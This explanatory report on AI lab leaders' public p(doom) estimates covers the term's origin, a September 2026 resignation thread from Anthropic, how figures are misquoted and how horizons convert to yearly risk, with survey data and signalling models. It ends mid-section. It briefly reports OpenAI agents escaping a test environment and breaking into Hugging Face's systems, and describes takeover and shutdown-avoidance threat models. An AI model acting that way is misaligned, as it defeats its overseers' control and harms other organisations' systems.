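# Public p(doom) statements by AI company leaders: what they signal and how they are used in competition and hiring

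## What p(doom) is and who states it

P(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that artificial intelligence (AI) causes an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. The notation comes from probability theory, where P(A) is the probability of an event A. Academics, journalists and politicians have offered estimates ranging from a tiny fraction of one percent to more than 99%. The estimates that draw the most attention come from people at the companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models, because these people have kept building them.

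### The ideas behind the number

The philosopher Toby Ord, building on Nick Bostrom's work, defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", which need not involve any deaths. A future in which everyone stays alive under AI systems that no human can ever overrule would probably qualify, but a nuclear war that killed a billion people and left the survivors able to rebuild would not.

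Most of the scenarios involve superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* sorts the fears into two groups. People might weaponize very powerful AI, for example by using it to make a biological weapon, or lose control of the AI.

Fear of losing control motivates research on alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue the aims its makers intend. Developers train a model by rewarding outputs that look good, rather than programming its aims directly, so they have to infer from its behaviour what it has learned to aim at. They can retrain a weak system if its aims turn out to be slightly wrong, but a superintelligent one might be able to stop them. Many researchers expect the most dangerous period to begin with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own more capable successors, possibly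 faster than people can check the results.

A p(doom) is a subjective probability. It measures how confident one person is, and two people with the same evidence can reasonably differ. An insurer can estimate the risk of a house fire by counting past fires, but there is no record of civilisations that built superintelligence from which to calculate how many survived. Subjective probabilities are usually given a firm meaning through bets. If you think an event has a 10% chance, you should pay up to $10 for a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens, since 0.10 × $100 = $10. *How to define p(doom) and why it matters*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, points out that this method fails for an apocalypse because nobody would be around to collect.

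Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose research underlies much of modern AI, puts the risk at 10% to 20%. Axios quotes him telling CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

### From a forum comment to general use

The earliest known use of the term is in a comment that Tim Tyler, a programmer, posted on LessWrong on 25 May 2009. LessWrong was then a new forum for people who wanted to reason better, many of whom worried about future AI. Tyler, a sceptic, was referring to the end of the world in general, not specifically to AI. He wondered why people had so consistently overestimated p(doom), and suggested that doom attracts attention and that frightening people is good marketing, a suspicion that chief executives now face too.

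People have been asking AI builders for a number since at least 2011. That year, a LessWrong user who was interviewing experts asked Shane Legg, who had co-founded the AI company DeepMind the year before, how likely it was that badly made AI would cause human extinction. Legg put the chance of extinction within about a year of human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. The interview is better remembered for his forecast of when such AI would arrive. TIME cites it for his estimate of a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2028.

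For the next decade, mostly LessWrong readers and AI safety researchers used the term, as a quick way to compare their views. It reached the wider public in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 that March. In July, Eisikovits (2023), in *The 'existential danger' from AI isn't like an atomic bomb*, described executives and safety researchers who had spent months offering "P(doom)" predictions. Eisikovits, a philosopher who thinks the fears are overblown, places the peak of that year's worry in May, when the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The leaders of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed it. In December, Business Insider India's *What's your (p)doom?* (2023) explained the term to general readers as new tech slang, alongside "rizz".

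Some people worried about AI risk wanted to drop the term almost immediately. King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, argued that it meant too many different things and that giving a high number had become a way to signal membership in the in-group. If that is right, a stated p(doom) is partly evidence about whom the speaker associates with.

### The companies and the people who lead them

Six companies and their leaders come up again and again in arguments about these statements.

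| Company | Leader | What it sells |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei, co-founder and chief executive | Access to its Claude models |
| OpenAI | Sam Altman, chief executive | ChatGPT subscriptions, and access to its models for businesses |
| Google DeepMind | Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chief executive | Gemini models, through its owner Google, which earns most of its money from advertising |
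| xAI | Elon Musk, founder of xAI and chief executive of SpaceX, which owns it | The Grok chatbot |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, founder and chief executive | Advertising on Facebook and Instagram; it also trains its own models |
| Nvidia | Jensen Huang, co-founder and chief executive | The processors on which most AI companies train and run their models |

Nvidia's income, unlike that of the other companies, depends mainly on how much computing power others buy. Google, Meta and Nvidia already had large businesses and publicly traded shares in the autumn of 2026, while Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time. Anthropic had filed confidentially in June and hoped to list as early as mid-October at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our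 lives”*. OpenAI was reportedly aiming for more than $1 trillion, with a date that had slipped towards 2027. Future shareholders in these two younger companies might therefore read anything insiders said that September about the end of the world.

In this report, lab leaders are the chief executives, founders, chief scientists and board members of companies that train frontier models. They decide, or help decide, what their companies build. Other employees, including senior ones, count as staff.

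### Numbers, warnings and talk of racing

Lab leaders talk about catastrophe in several ways that news reports tend not to distinguish. Some give a number. Amodei told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", and Musk has put the risk as high as 20% (Axios, *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*).

Others warn of catastrophe without giving a probability. Altman once described the bad case as "lights out for all of us", a line that Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* lists under "AI Panic Marketing". In September 2026 he told Axios that "we are just sailing in unknown waters". Neither he nor Hassabis has said much more about the probability than that it is above zero. The 2023 extinction statement also gave no probability. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, wrote that if people build superintelligence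 without more robust alignment, he expects humanity to lose control of it permanently, but his remark did not include an estimate of how likely people are to build it that way.

A statement about racing instead concerns what the companies are doing. The speaker says that they are hurrying towards dangerous AI, usually because their rivals are. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote on 6 September 2026 that racing towards recursive self-improvement was risky. Nolan reports that Pachocki favoured both voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules for all AI companies.

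The distinction matters for checking these claims. You can compare a number with the same person's earlier ones, and ask which event it covers and by when. A warning without a number is consistent with almost any belief from 1% to 99%, so very little could count against it. You can test talk of racing, at least in part, against companies' releases and spending, and whether they ever pause.

### September 2026

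On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He was 27 and wrote seven posts, according to *I Agree With Jacob* by the blogger paddo (2026). Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous quantities of text. He had been at Anthropic for only the last four months and left before any of his shares there vested, he told Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

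Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reproduces the thread at length. Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He said the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end ...". He insisted that this was not a marketing stunt, and said that executives and senior researchers who chose sensible-sounding phrases for the press expressed fear in private.

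He also tried to explain why they carry on. He thought many people at OpenAI had not taken in what was at stake, while people at Anthropic had, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no one else would act responsibly. This is the race argument, which holds that a careful company should build dangerous AI because less careful ones will build it anyway. Coxon called accepting the race a "hubristic gamble". He thought American labs could still agree to slow down, and that preventing a global race might take a temporary ban on improving what models can do.

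The thread contained a warning and an accusation of racing, but no probability. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and was not resigning, gave one in his reply. He wrote that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. He also wrote that the risk from present models was low, and that his worry was superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement.

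Coxon's deadline, the "end of the decade", is about 2030, while Hubinger's "next decade" runs to 2036. Retellings soon confused the two. In paddo's summary, Hubinger puts the chance of extinction at over 10% "this decade", about six years earlier than the deadline he gave.

Hubinger's figure was not unusual for the field. Nolan compares it with a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts, in which the typical respondent gave a 5% chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome, and 10% when asked specifically about humans losing control of advanced AI. Colleagues also supported him. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes a post by Samuel Marks, another team lead at Anthropic, who wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

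All of these people were staff. Coxon had been at the company for four months and Hubinger ran a research team, and neither could commit Anthropic to anything. Coxon and Marks gave second-hand accounts of more senior people's fears, though Amodei said within days that he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed.

The thread drew more views than any earlier warning of its kind. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, reported that it had passed 100 million views overnight. Axios soon reported more than 110 million, Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, reported more than 150 million on 10 September, and paddo counted 169 million by 13 September. One person can account for several views. Hubinger's reply had 9.6 million, according to a BBC report carried by MyJoyOnline. Jan Leike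 and Mrinank Sharma had said similar things, but Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, gives 6.1 million views for Leike's resignation from OpenAI in May 2024 and roughly 1 million for Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026.

To explain why Coxon drew a larger audience than Leike or Sharma, Forlini points to Hubinger's quick agreement and to a recent incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Lichtenberg thinks public anger about data centres had made people more receptive, and suggests there may also have been what the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, then repeat it, so others hear it more. This happens as easily with false claims as with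 true ones, so the size of the audience is no reason to think Coxon more likely to be right than Leike or Sharma.

Axios reported that many people took Hubinger's reply for a public relations blunder, or for fear marketing weeks before a share sale. Newport called it a threat in the title of a response, *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. Part of the trouble is that 10% means something different inside a lab. Axios suggests that it can be shorthand there for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, whereas almost nobody would board a plane with a 10% chance of disaster.

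There was little other evidence. Forlini complained that Coxon had offered no emails, screenshots or specific examples, and quoted the journalist Ian Krietzberg's objection that Coxon had revealed nothing non-public about either company's practices. A legislator's aide or an investor reading the thread that week had the words, some idea of who was speaking, and the companies' public record, but could not see the unreleased models that the staff had seen. What can such a reader reasonably conclude when a person who builds AI says that it might kill everyone?

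## Establishing what a leader's number claims

Before deciding whether to believe a p(doom), you have to find out what the person said. Headlines often omit the words that gave the figure its meaning, so it helps to check a recording, a transcript or the speaker's own post for the event, the time horizon (the period within which the event would have to happen), any condition, the date and the speaker's role. A condition makes the figure a conditional probability, the probability of the event on a stated assumption, such as that companies build superintelligence as fast as they can. Someone who puts the chance of disaster at 50% if companies do this, but doubts that they will, might put the overall chance at 10%.

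### Paul Christiano's figures

Paul Christiano is a useful case because he has given several figures and explained most of them. Headlines call him an OpenAI board member. More precisely, the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, appointed him to its board and to its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety practices across OpenAI. He is a non-voting observer on the board of the company itself, OpenAI Group PBC. These roles make him a lab leader, but he isn't an employee, and in November 2026 he stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen, so his figures are not OpenAI's.

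Christiano (2026) put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, written when he joined in September. The rest of the statement suggests he meant the risk of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" of AI. He called the estimates "all-things-considered", which forecasters use for a judgement that takes into account everything they know, including the opinions of people who disagree with them. Allowing for those opinions can change an estimate a lot. In 2024, Geoffrey Hinton's own impression was a risk above 50%, but he came down to 10% to 20% after considering other people's views, so a reporter could accurately quote either number.

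Christiano then gave three public lectures in Toronto, beginning on 9 November. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, defined an AI takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and run the world as humans do now, and even Donald Trump could no more stop them than you or I could stop the US military. A takeover without deaths would still count, though he thought it reasonably likely that many people would die. He called the risk within three years "high" and said that any number would only express somebody's opinion. He did say that the chance of a takeover would be "something like a coin flip" if people built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He hoped the real chance was much lower, because he didn't expect them to go that fast.

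A week later, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pressed Paul Christiano for a figure. Christiano answered that the next year looks "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly worse than 10% if developers go full speed ahead (*Paul Christiano*, Patel 2026).

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, quoted this accurately but put a rounder version in the headline, which makes the change from September's 4% look like a big jump in two months. Christiano was choosing between two orders of magnitude, 1% and 10%. The halfway point between them in ratio terms is about 3.2%, so someone who still believed 4% could have given the same answer. He had probably become more worried, since Constantin reports that he pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month, but his answer doesn't show by how much.

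Fortune (2023) reported two older estimates that Paul Christiano gave in a podcast interview. He put the chance of "doom" after AI reaches human level at 50%, and the chance of an AI takeover that leaves most humans dead at 10% to 20%. By "doom" he meant that humanity irreversibly messes up its future, by any route, within ten years of building powerful AI. The Independent's *ChatGPT creator says there's 50% chance AI ends in 'doom'* gave the larger figure in its headline without mentioning that it applied after AI reaches human level. The headline also called him the creator of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released the year after he left, although he had helped invent a training method behind it. Public lists of p(doom) estimates still print 50% beside his name.

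So Christiano's name can appear next to 4%, 10%, 15%, 20% or 50%, and he need not have contradicted himself once.

### The record for other leaders

*A Compilation of Tech Executives' Statements on AI Existential Risk*, by the journalist Garrison Lovely, is the most useful source for statements made before 2025 because it quotes whole answers. Dario Amodei gave his well-known "10 to 25%" on a podcast in October 2023, as the chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong" on the scale of human civilisation, and he set no deadline. He added together the risks of a model itself going wrong, people or states misusing it, AI setting off conflict between them, and society failing to cope. Some of those outcomes would be existential catastrophes, but a terrible war that civilisation survived would not.

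When an interviewer asked again in November 2024, Amodei declined to give a number and said he had never liked the term p(doom). In September 2025, at an Axios conference in Washington, he gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". According to Mint, this covered severe misuse and the destabilising of society as well as existential threats, and he gave the other 75% to very good outcomes. He left no probability for a mediocre future, which suggests he was roughly dividing the possibilities into bad and good. The 25% figure doesn't show that his estimate had risen since 2023, because it was already the top of his range then and the event he was estimating may have changed.

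Elon Musk's figures come mostly from second-hand reports. eWeek dates his 20% estimate to 2024. In late 2023, BeInCrypto, a cryptocurrency news site, quoted him as saying the chance of AI killing everyone was "above zero", but "I think it's low". Either he became more worried or he considers 20% low.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* quotes Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, telling the podcaster Lex Fridman that the underlying risk is "actually pretty high", though he was optimistic because he expected humanity to rally as the danger grew. The 10% estimate from that conversation is Fridman's. Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, told Royle (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out*, that the chance of extinction is "not zero" and that anything more precise would be a guess. The headline calls her chief AI officer, which is a different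 job, and she counts as senior staff rather than a lab leader.

| Speaker | Date | Figure or words | Event | Horizon and condition | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | October 2023 | 10–25% | Catastrophe on the scale of civilisation, including misuse and conflict | No horizon, no condition | Lovely |
| Dario Amodei | September 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | No horizon, no condition | Mint |
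| Elon Musk, xAI | 2024 | 20% | AI destroys humanity | No horizon, no condition | eWeek |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | January 2023 | "Lights out for all of us" | Extinction, as the worst case | No probability | Lovely |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | February 2024 | Above zero | "Doom", undefined | No horizon, no condition | Podcast interview |
| Sundar Pichai, Google | June 2025 | "Actually pretty high" | "Doom", undefined | The risk before humanity rallies against it | Axios |
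| Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind | August 2026 | "Not zero" | Extinction | No horizon, no condition | Royle |
| Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta | April 2024 | Below 0.01% | AI wipes out humanity | No horizon, no condition | Press report |
| Paul Christiano, OpenAI Foundation | September 2026 | 4% and 15% | Irreversible loss of control | One year and three years, all things considered | *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* |
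| Paul Christiano | 9 November 2026 | "Something like a coin flip" | AI takeover | Only if people build AI as fast as they can | Christiano |
| Paul Christiano | 16 November 2026 | Nearer 10% than 1% | AI takeover | One year; higher at full speed | Patel |

Christiano is the only person in the table who gave a time frame with his number. LeCun, who has since left Meta, said the risk was lower than that of an asteroid wiping us out, so we at least know what scale he had in mind.

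Altman has talked about catastrophe for longer than most AI company leaders, and the date of a statement matters more for him than for anyone, because quotes from different years support very different views of his p(doom). In June 2015, while he was co-founding OpenAI, he said that AI "will probably, most likely lead to the end of the world". Taken literally, that is a p(doom) above 50%. By November 2023 he was saying "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct", and in his September 2024 essay about the coming age of AI he named no risk except changes to jobs. Later, at a Federal Reserve event, he listed three scenarios that worried him. In the first, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI CEO reveals what it is about AI that keeps him awake*, a bad actor gets superintelligence before anyone else.

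Reassuring statements also have time horizons. In April 2024 Mark Zuckerberg said that nothing his company or others would work on in the next year came anywhere near existential risk. That forecast covered only the period to April 2025, so quoting it today as his view of superintelligence goes beyond what he said.

Leaders of the same company can give different estimates. Anthropic co-founder Benjamin Mann gave a range of 0% to 10% in July 2025, and fellow co-founder Amodei said 25% two months later.

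### How numbers change in retelling

The statements of September 2026 show how quickly this happens. The blogger paddo merged Hubinger's ten-year deadline with Coxon's "end of the decade", and so did the Los Angeles Times. Its article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* keeps the two apart in the body, but the bullet points at the top state that researchers estimate a greater than 10% chance that AI could wipe out humanity "this decade". Most people who open a news article probably read the bullet points and little else.

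The Irish Times misattributed the figure to a "whistleblower" at Anthropic, apparently Coxon, and wrongly set the deadline at the next football World Cup. L'Express, a French-language newspaper in Toronto, got the ten years right but also named Coxon as the source. The misattribution changes who is making the claim and what else that person believes, since Coxon had resigned in protest while Hubinger was staying.

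Some coverage got this right. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* did so in its headline. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, a column arguing that the fear was misplaced, Franzen (2026) attributed both statements correctly and linked to the original posts.

Some reports misstate where a person said something. eWeek attributes Amodei's 10–25% to an interview with Liron Shapira, who hosts a podcast about AI doom. Lovely credits Shapira only with supplying a clip, which shows the November 2024 exchange in which Amodei refuses to give a number. Most likely, someone mistook Shapira, who shared the video, for the interviewer. The same eWeek article says Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told Wired in June 2023 that runaway AI could be "a real problem". Nadella said that to CBS in February, and qualified it with "if it happens". In June he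 told Wired that he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving.

Retelling also changes the event a number refers to. Axios turned Amodei's 10–25% into the odds that AI "wipes away our species", and Royle explained Amodei's 25% as being about "our existence". Both dropped the misuse, conflict and social breakdown that Amodei had included, so readers got the same number for a much worse outcome. Retelling can also make a claim milder. When Pichai told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* in 2023 that the downside was humanity losing control of the technology, the narrator explained that he meant control over disinformation and fake images. Pichai's own sentence, in the exchange Lovely prints, contains no such limit.

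The condition attached to a number is the part most easily lost. Christiano gave his coin-flip odds for the fastest possible development and set no deadline. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, opens by saying that a coin toss may be the best odds available for averting a takeover "over the next year or so". Christiano's full sentence, including the condition, appears two paragraphs later. By contrast, EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) kept the condition, reporting that the figure holds if AI companies fail to take proactive steps.

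*Driverless* (Wells, 2026) has a subtitle stating that AI "will probably kill most of us". On the first night in Toronto, Christiano, a board member, had made a weaker but still astonishing claim, that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room. The most likely cause of death need not be probable. Heart disease is the leading cause of death in the United States, but it accounts for only about one death in five.

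### From a horizon to a yearly risk

Two figures with different horizons are hard to compare until you put them on the same scale, and yearly risk is the easiest one. Suppose the risk in each year is the same, r. The chance of getting through one year is then 1 − r, and the chance of getting through n years is (1 − r) multiplied by itself n times. If P is the total risk over the n years, then

r = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n)

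Hubinger put the risk at "more than" 10% over ten years, which leaves less than a 90% chance of getting through all ten. If the risk is the same every year, it is at least about 1.05% a year, because the tenth root of 0.90 is 0.9895. That is close to the chance that a 60-year-old American dies in a given year.

| Statement | Horizon | Equal yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, more than 10% | 10 years | More than 1.05% |
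| The same 10%, misreported as falling before the 2030 World Cup | Just under 4 years | About 2.8% |
| Christiano in September 2026, 15% | 3 years | About 5.3% |
| Hinton, 10–20% | 30 years | About 0.35–0.74% |
| Amodei, 25% | None given | Cannot be converted |

The slip from "next decade" to "this decade" therefore makes the yearly risk more than two and a half times as high. Christiano's 15% sounds only a little worse than Hubinger's 10%, but per year it is about five times as high. Some of that gap arises because Christiano's estimate is for loss of control, which people might survive, while Hubinger's is for everyone dying.

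The yearly risk implied by Amodei's 25% depends on the period he had in mind. It would be 5.6% if he meant five years, but 0.29%, about twenty times lower, if he meant a century.

Assuming equal risk each year simplifies the calculation, but few people who worry about AI believe the risk is equal. Christiano's own figures contradict it, since he gave 4% for the first year and 15% for all three. These imply a 96% chance of getting through the first year and an 85% chance of getting through all three, so the chance of getting through the second and third, having survived the first, is 0.85 ÷ 0.96, or about 88.5%. That is a risk of roughly 5.9% for each of those two years. His estimates therefore imply that the risk rises, which fits his remark in Toronto that much of it lies further out. The yearly figure is useful for comparing speakers, but not for predicting what happens in any particular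 year.

### Whether a leader's number adds information

A leader's estimate deserves extra attention only if it contains information that other people's estimates don't. The obvious comparison is with AI researchers in general. In 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. One question was about the chance that AI causes human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, within 100 years. The median answer was 5%, but a minority of very high answers raised the mean to 14.4%. Depending on the question's wording, 38% to 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

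On that evidence, Amodei's 10–25% is not unusual. It places him in the more worried half of his field, or slightly beyond it, which a reader who knew about the survey could have guessed, since he founded a company that advertises its concern for safety. Hubinger's figure is more unusual than it looks because it covers only ten years. The risk over a hundred years can't be lower than the risk over ten, so his estimate for a hundred years must also be more than 10%, which is at least twice the median.

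Publishing papers about AI doesn't make a person good at forecasting, though, and good forecasters have given much lower numbers. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 89 superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records on shorter-range questions, and 80 experts on various risks made estimates and tried to persuade one another over several months. The median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and the chance of an AI catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity at about 2.1%. The AI experts' medians were 3% and 12%. The Irish Times attributes the lower figures to both the superforecasters and "other experts", which hides the fact that the superforecasters and AI experts differed by a factor of about eight on extinction and that months of argument barely moved them.

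Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth, but their poor track record on AI is some reason to doubt it. In the same tournament, they gave about a 2% chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave about 9%. It happened in July 2025. The experts did badly too, and being wrong about the speed of progress doesn't make the superforecasters wrong about extinction. But it weakens the argument for trusting them, which rests on their track record.

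Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts to find out where such gaps come from. The experts fell into two camps, one that saw AI as a tool people can control and one that saw it as an agent they might not be able to control. Although 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all find it useful to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with ideas like this one. They may be less worried because they don't know the arguments, or they may not have read the arguments because they find the subject implausible. The survey can't show which explanation is right.

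Lab leaders have seen models the public hasn't and know their own plans, which should make them better than outsiders at judging how soon something will happen. Christiano's statement in September, for instance, relies on OpenAI's prediction that AI might be able to automate AI research fully within 18 months, and OpenAI is in a better position than a superforecaster to make that prediction. Inside knowledge helps less in judging whether a superintelligent system would try to take over or how governments would react, and these questions are a large part of any p(doom). There is also a selection effect, because people who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to start AI companies and would have given high numbers before they saw anything confidential.

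A leader's statement is informative if it has a short horizon or has changed for a stated reason. Christiano's figures from autumn 2026 have a short horizon and come with reasons. Amodei gave no horizon for his 25% and didn't explain how he reached it, so a reader who already knows the surveys learns very little from it.

### Whether such a number is usable at all

Some critics think these numbers should carry no weight in public policy. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* makes the fullest case for this view. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote the essay in 2024 and reposted it in October 2026, when talk of p(doom) had reached Washington. They argue that there are only three known ways to justify a probability to a sceptic, and that each fails for AI existential risk.

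Induction needs a reference class, a set of similar past cases like the insurer's house fires, and extinction by AI has none. Forecasters have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass casualties, but Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these is evidence about whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it. They admit that choosing a reference class always takes some intuition, even for car insurance, but think that extinction by AI is further from any precedent than the political upheavals that good forecasters have predicted well.

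Deduction requires a reliable theory. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids because orbits follow known physics, and they also have a record of past impacts. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI systems and societies will behave.

That leaves subjective judgement as the basis for a leader's number. If a weather forecaster says "10%" hundreds of times, anyone can check whether it rained on about a tenth of those days, but a person's estimate for the end of the world can never be checked this way. AI as Normal Technology concludes that p(doom) hides vague intuitions behind "a facade of quantification", so that policymakers mistake a guess for the output of a method.

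People who give these estimates concede that they are imprecise. Christiano told his Toronto audience that there was no quantitative model and no reference class to turn to, and wrote in September that his numbers were a way of conveying how big he thinks the problem is. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who had put the chance of avoiding one kind of AI catastrophe at 90%, said that at another time of day he might have said 80% or 95%. Those answers imply a risk anywhere between 5% and 20%, a fourfold range from one person. If the estimators themselves hold their numbers this loosely, a legislator shouldn't make any policy that depends on the difference between 10% and 15%.

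The numbers can still be useful. People have to make decisions about unrepeatable events all the time, such as whether to go to war or whom to marry, and someone who refuses to estimate the chances still acts on an unexamined estimate. The decision often depends on whether the risk is above some threshold, and a rough estimate can settle that.

If a safety measure would cut the risk of a catastrophe by a tenth and cost 0.1% of what the catastrophe would destroy, it would be worth paying for when the risk is above 1%, because a tenth of the risk would then be more than 0.1%. Setting aside their different horizons, Hubinger's 10% and the tournament experts' 3% are above that threshold and the superforecasters' 0.38% is below it, so their disagreement affects whether to adopt the measure. If the measure were ten times cheaper, the threshold would drop to 0.1%, and the superforecasters' estimate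 would justify it too. Of the people mentioned so far who gave a number, only LeCun would clearly refuse. Most of the dispute over p(doom) therefore doesn't matter when deciding whether to take cheap precautions.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue, mainly on grounds of legitimacy, that a democratic state shouldn't restrict people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and that it owes an explanation to the people a restriction harms. Their example is a ban on releasing AI models openly, which would hurt particular companies and users to prevent a speculative danger. They have no such objection to companies and other private decision makers using forecasts. By their standard, an investor or a job candidate may give a lab leader's number whatever weight seems right, but a legislator's aide needs to ask for the reasoning behind it and judge that.

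This seems mostly right to me as a rule for expensive or coercive laws, and too strict for cheap ones.

Even an excellent estimate, given as a single number, hides how much the risk depends on what people do. In Véliz's slogan, the future "doesn't get predicted – it gets produced". Two lab leaders could both say 10%. The first might think the risk is 10% whether or not companies slow down. The second might think it is 50% if companies race at full speed and 2% if they slow down, with a one in six chance that they race. The second leader's total is 1/6 × 50% plus 5/6 × 2%, which is also 10%. Yet the first has no reason to support a slowdown, while the second thinks it would cut the risk by a factor of 25.

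Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, thinks the underlying risk is high but is optimistic because he expects people to rally against it. His optimism therefore depends on other people not sharing it, since they might not rally if his confidence led them all to relax.

A legislator questioning a lab leader would do better to ask for two p(doom) estimates, one assuming every company races at full speed and one assuming they all slow down until the safety work has caught up. The gap between the two shows how much the leader thinks a slowdown would change the risk.

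## Weighing what a statement costs the speaker

A lab leader could answer both of those questions without believing either answer. Nobody can check a belief directly, but you can ask what the speaker stood to lose by speaking, and whether someone who didn't believe the warning would have accepted the same loss. Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s, and we can use their models to explain why the same words can deserve very different weight in a podcast interview and in a resignation letter.

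### Cheap talk and costly signals

Cheap talk is a statement that costs the speaker the same whether or not it is true. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published the standard model of it in 1982. In the model, a sender knows something that a receiver doesn't, such as how dangerous a technology is, and sends a message about it. The receiver then makes a decision that matters to both of them. Crawford and Sobel found that the receiver can learn something if the two want roughly the same thing, but the message will be vague.

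Suppose the true danger is a number from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely as far as the public knows, and the sender always wants the public to act as if it were 0.1 higher than it is. If the public believed exact figures, a sender who knew the danger was 0.3 would report 0.4. The public would learn to subtract 0.1, the sender would add more to compensate, and exact figures would soon convey nothing. The sender can credibly convey only whether the danger is above or below 0.3. On hearing "below", the public acts as if the danger were 0.15, the middle of that range, and on hearing "above" it acts as if the danger were 0.65. A sender at exactly 0.3 wants a response of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so no sender above or below 0.3 gains by lying. If the sender wants to exaggerate by 0.25 or more, no message is credible.

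Real leaders don't fit this model neatly, and some would rather soothe the public than alarm it. Still, the model suggests that a leader with a stake in the public's reaction may be able to convey that they are worried, but probably not whether their estimate is 10% or 25%.

Michael Spence showed in 1973 how people can reveal their ability by doing something that would be too expensive for less able people. In his model, employers can't tell which applicants are able. Suppose an able worker is worth $100,000 more to an employer than a less able one, and a degree costs the able worker $60,000 in fees and effort but the less able one $120,000, because the less able one finds the course much harder. If employers pay the extra $100,000 only to graduates, the able worker gains $40,000 by getting a degree and the less able one would lose $20,000. Only able people take the degree, so it identifies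 them even if the course teaches nothing useful.

The signal works because the two costs differ. If the degree cost everyone $60,000, everyone would take it and employers would learn nothing. A costly signal is therefore a statement or act that would leave an insincere sender worse off. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, a study of hiring and entrepreneurship, applies the same reasoning to job candidates' signals, which generative AI has made much easier to produce.

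Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, applied these models to AI companies. She argues that a declaration of ethical intent can't work as a signal on its own, because a company can make one without changing what it does. Her framework also implies that a careful company might be unable to compete if it made the sacrifices needed for a convincing signal.

### Four kinds of cost

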